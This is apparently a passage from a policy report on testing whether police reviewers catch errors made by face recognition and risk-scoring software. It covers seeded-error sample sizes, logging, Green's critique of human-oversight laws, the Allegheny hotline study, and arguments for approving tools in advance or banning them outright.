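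CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), from a US forensic statistics centre, summarises two years of fingerprint tests in Houston. The laboratory planted 376 prints in 144 cases, and the examiners made no false matches. They reported no match for 41% of the prints, although the right person was in the database. The search software had put that person among its top 10 results only 41.7% of the time, and when it returned the right person, examiners wrongly dismissed the match only twice. Giving the examiners ready-made pairs of prints to compare would not have revealed that the search was the main problem.

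Finding no false matches does not mean the risk is zero. Even if all 376 prints had given an examiner a chance to make a false match, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%.

### How many test cases a force needs

To estimate a catch rate *c* to within a margin of error *E*, at 95% confidence, a force needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *c*(1 − *c*) ÷ *E*²

seeded errors. For a catch rate near 70% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.21 ÷ 0.01, which rounds up to 81. Other questions need more cases:

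| What the force wants to know | Seeded cases needed |
|---|---|
| A catch rate near 70%, to within 10 points | 81 wrong matches |
| A catch rate near 70%, to within 5 points | 323 wrong matches |
| A false rejection rate near 10%, to within 5 points | 139 right matches |
| Whether a change has raised the catch rate from 70% to 80% | About 290 wrong matches before it and 290 after |

The last row assumes that the force wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

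Without seeding, finding 81 errors would take far more work. If 1% of real matches are wrong, the force would have to investigate about 8,100 randomly chosen matches thoroughly enough to establish whether each one is correct.

A sample large enough to judge a team can be much too small to judge its members. If 10 reviewers share 81 seeded errors, each gets about eight. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors over the long run will catch four or fewer out of eight about one time in five, so a supervisor should not discipline anyone over a result like that.

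### What to record

A force cannot tell from a low catch rate alone what to fix. The reviewers may be rushing, for example, or they may judge well until they see the software's answer. Good logs help the force distinguish these problems.

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The output as the reviewer saw it, with the score, threshold and software version | Whether errors increased after a change to the system |
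| Judgement before seeing the AI's answer, where possible | How well the reviewer does without the AI |
| Final judgement | How often the AI changed the reviewer's mind, and in which direction |
| Time spent on the case | Approvals too fast to involve a check |
| Reasons for accepting or rejecting, and any outside evidence | Whether the reviewer looked beyond the two pictures |
| What happened afterwards | Errors that someone discovered later |

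Time is the easiest of these to misread, because a ten-minute approval may only mean that the reviewer was on the phone.

### Four ways to decide the same cases

A force could measure a catch rate of 70% and still not know whether it has chosen the best arrangement. To find out, it could have the same cases decided in four ways and randomly assign reviewers among the three that involve people.

| Arrangement | What the comparison shows |
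|---|---|
| Person alone | How accurate reviewers are without the tool |
| AI alone | Whether the tool is more accurate than the reviewers |
| Person with AI | Whether the tool improves the reviewer's decisions, and whether the reviewer improves on the tool |
| Person judges first, then sees the AI's answer | Whether changing the order helps |

An evaluation of human review has a serious gap if it doesn't also test the software alone. Kokje and colleagues found that the tool can improve people's decisions without making them better than the software's own.

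The test set needs many wrong outputs, or there will be too few to measure how often reviewers catch them. The force must then adjust the results to the proportion of right and wrong matches in real work, because a reviewer who rejects many right matches does more damage when nearly all matches are right. It should also repeat the test with the usual case information available, since facts from outside the photographs may be reviewers' most useful contribution.

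### The argument that human oversight does not work

Few governments ask for this kind of evidence before they rely on human review. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that all three approaches fail, in four steps:

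1. The policies let governments use an algorithm as long as a person oversees its individual outputs. They therefore assume that people can do this.
2. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do it reliably. They follow wrong advice and reject right advice, and neither explanations nor training solves the problem.
3. A requirement for human oversight therefore makes faulty algorithms seem safe enough to use, without making them safe.
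4. When something goes wrong, the person who approved the output takes the blame instead of the leaders who chose the algorithm and the company that built it.

Green illustrates the third step with *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about risk scores in sentencing. The court worried about the score's accuracy but allowed its use because judges keep their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. This reasoning is circular. A score is pointless if it must not change any sentence, and if it may, judges have to correct its errors, yet research suggests that they often depart from scores in harsher and racially biased ways.

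Detroit is the example for the fourth step. After police there wrongly arrested Robert Williams, all three companies behind the face recognition system blamed the people who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Green replies that police leaders had chosen a poorly tested system, of a kind known to be less accurate on Black faces, for the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

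### How well the argument holds up

The first step is hard to dispute because neither the EU AI Act nor the UK's revised Data Protection Act requires a police force to show what share of errors its reviewers catch.

The second step has a well-known counterexample. Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 they began to receive a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases. The software also flagged some high-risk cases for "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. A technical fault made some of the scores and flags wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the software should have displayed and compared it with the workers' decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

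Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of the cases that the software had flagged by mistake. They were therefore more likely to reject a wrong flag than a right one, which is better than rejecting flags at random, but most of the wrong flags still led to an investigation.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. These decisions seem to have been good, because after investigating, the agency provided services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the others. When scores were too high, workers clearly corrected for it only in the highest range. For policing, this is the less encouraging finding, because an exaggerated risk score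 is more like a false match than a missed match.

The workers had several advantages. They knew what the caller had said, could look up the original records, and had made the same decisions for years without a score. The fault had corrupted the software's inputs but not the records, so a worker who checked the records could see what the software had missed. An examiner who has only the same two photographs as the software cannot do this. De-Arteaga and colleagues also ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well. Their study looked back at past decisions, so they could not test which of these advantages mattered.

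Some individuals also outperform the software, as almost a third of participants did in Kokje and colleagues' first experiment. Green's evidence is mostly about what people do on average, and a police force can choose its reviewers. But some of the best scores in any test come from luck, so the force would need to retest the high scorers before relying on them.

The third step is harder to test, because nobody knows which tools governments would have refused without the promise of human review. But the promise does not always satisfy a court, as South Wales Police found in *Bridges*.

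Blame can extend beyond the officer, as the cases against Detroit and Reno show, but it took lawsuits to involve the cities. Green would still hold front-line staff to some accountability, judging them by whether they could reasonably have been expected to do what the policy asked.

The argument is therefore strong against a force that only assumes its reviewers catch errors. A force whose reviewers caught a high proportion of errors in realistic, secret tests would have a good reply to the second step, and the third and fourth steps would then be much weaker.

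### Proving that oversight works before adoption

Green's alternative is institutional oversight, which moves the main check from individual decisions to the decision to adopt the tool. An agency first has to justify in writing its decision to use the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or an elected body then has to approve the plan before the agency can start.

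The evidence would come from experiments. Developers would first run quick, cheap tests of how members of the public use the algorithm, then test the staff who would use it at work. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could oversee it. Afterwards, the agency would keep monitoring staff, for example by checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

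For the second stage, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on how they plan to use and control it, and the council discusses the report at a public meeting.

A police force could combine this with the four-way comparison. It would publish the minimum catch rate it would accept, run the test, and give the council the results whether or not its reviewers passed. Staff in a trial know they are being watched, so their scores would probably be too high, and the council's approval should expire unless seeded tests in real work confirm those scores.

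Small forces could not easily do all this, and having each of the 43 forces in England and Wales test the same product would be wasteful. JUSTICE has called for an independent national body that would set mandatory standards for police AI, help forces test against them, and include a panel or assembly of citizens. Alex Murray, who leads on AI for the National Police Chiefs' Council, supports the idea. A national body could fund better experiments, but it would still need local results, because reviewers in one force may be much busier or less skilled than those in another.

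Public approval is also a limited safeguard. A council could approve a popular system whose mistakes fall mainly on a minority of its voters, which is a reason to require the evidence as well as the vote.

### Should the reviewer step aside?

If the software is more accurate than the reviewer, a police force might do better without the reviewer. Green accepts this when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In Green's view, the algorithm should mostly decide in those cases, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

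In a hypothetical case, software returns 500 matches, of which 480 are right. A reviewer rejects 8 of the 20 wrong matches, but also 28 of the right ones.

| | Software alone | With the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, of 500 | 480 | 460 |
| Wrong matches accepted | 20 | 12 |
| Right matches lost | 0 | 28 |

The reviewer makes the system less accurate overall, losing 28 correct matches, but spares eight innocent people a visit from the police. The reviewer is worth keeping if accepting a wrong match is more than 3.5 times (28 ÷ 8) as bad as losing a correct one. That is easy to believe when a match leads to an arrest, but less so when an analyst only opens a file.

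If the reviewer caught no errors, this defence would fail, and keeping a person involved would need another reason. One possible reason is responsibility, since someone should answer for a decision to arrest. But an officer's signature does not make a wrong arrest less likely, and a force can take responsibility for its software without asking an officer to pretend to have checked it.

A better reason for human review is that people can find evidence the software does not have, such as phone records. If a face examiner is weak, it may make sense to have someone look for that evidence instead of asking for a second opinion on the faces. The Allegheny workers' success also seems to have depended on information outside the score.

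People also need a chance to contest a decision. A suspect may have an innocent explanation that nobody thought to look for, and should be able to give it to someone with the power to act on it. A right to appeal comes too late for this, and, as Green points out, many people lack the knowledge or money to use it. This is a reason to have a person listen to the suspect before an arrest, but not to have a person approve every comparison. Software already rules out almost everyone who walks past a police camera as a watchlist match, without human review.

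### When to ban a use outright

Some critics think police should not use certain tools even with excellent reviewers. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) states the Electronic Frontier Foundation's position that police use of face recognition is too dangerous to allow, "whether it is fully accurate or not".

The case against relying on review is partly practical. Guariglia cites the Washington Post's investigation as proof that officers routinely ignore the rule that a match is only a lead. The investigation is good evidence against trusting written rules, but it does not show that stricter rules would fail. Judges, for example, might still prevent most of these arrests by refusing every warrant application that lacked independent evidence.

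The objection to surveillance is different because it would remain even if reviewers caught every error. The Metropolitan Police scanned about 26,000 faces in Croydon to produce 17 alerts, and perfect review of those alerts would not make it more acceptable to scan everyone else. Green adds that effective review could make an unjust system harder to oppose, since its supporters could point to the quality of the checks.

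A ban also has drawbacks. Police would lose correct matches along with wrong ones, including some that lead to violent offenders, and officers might ask agencies elsewhere to run their searches. People who accept the surveillance objection may find these drawbacks acceptable. Those who mainly fear wrongful arrests have reason to try a strict corroboration rule first.

Several American cities and states have banned or suspended police use of face recognition or predictive policing. In Europe, 62 civil society groups asked the EU to prohibit a longer list of uses, including predictive policing and criminal risk assessment. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act allowed most of them as "high-risk" systems, so it still matters whether human oversight works.

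The case for a ban on these grounds is strongest when nobody can check an output before it does harm. If police detain a man because software predicts that he will commit a crime, a reviewer cannot look up whether the prediction is right, and the detention may prevent anyone from ever finding out. Testing reviewers on old cases would not fully solve this, because the outcomes depended partly on what the police did. This uncertainty matters less when police use a forecast to offer protection, as Spain does with VioGén, because a mistaken high score then mostly wastes police time. A legislature could therefore forbid police to detain or charge anyone because of a forecast, but still let them use forecasts to decide which victims need a patrol.
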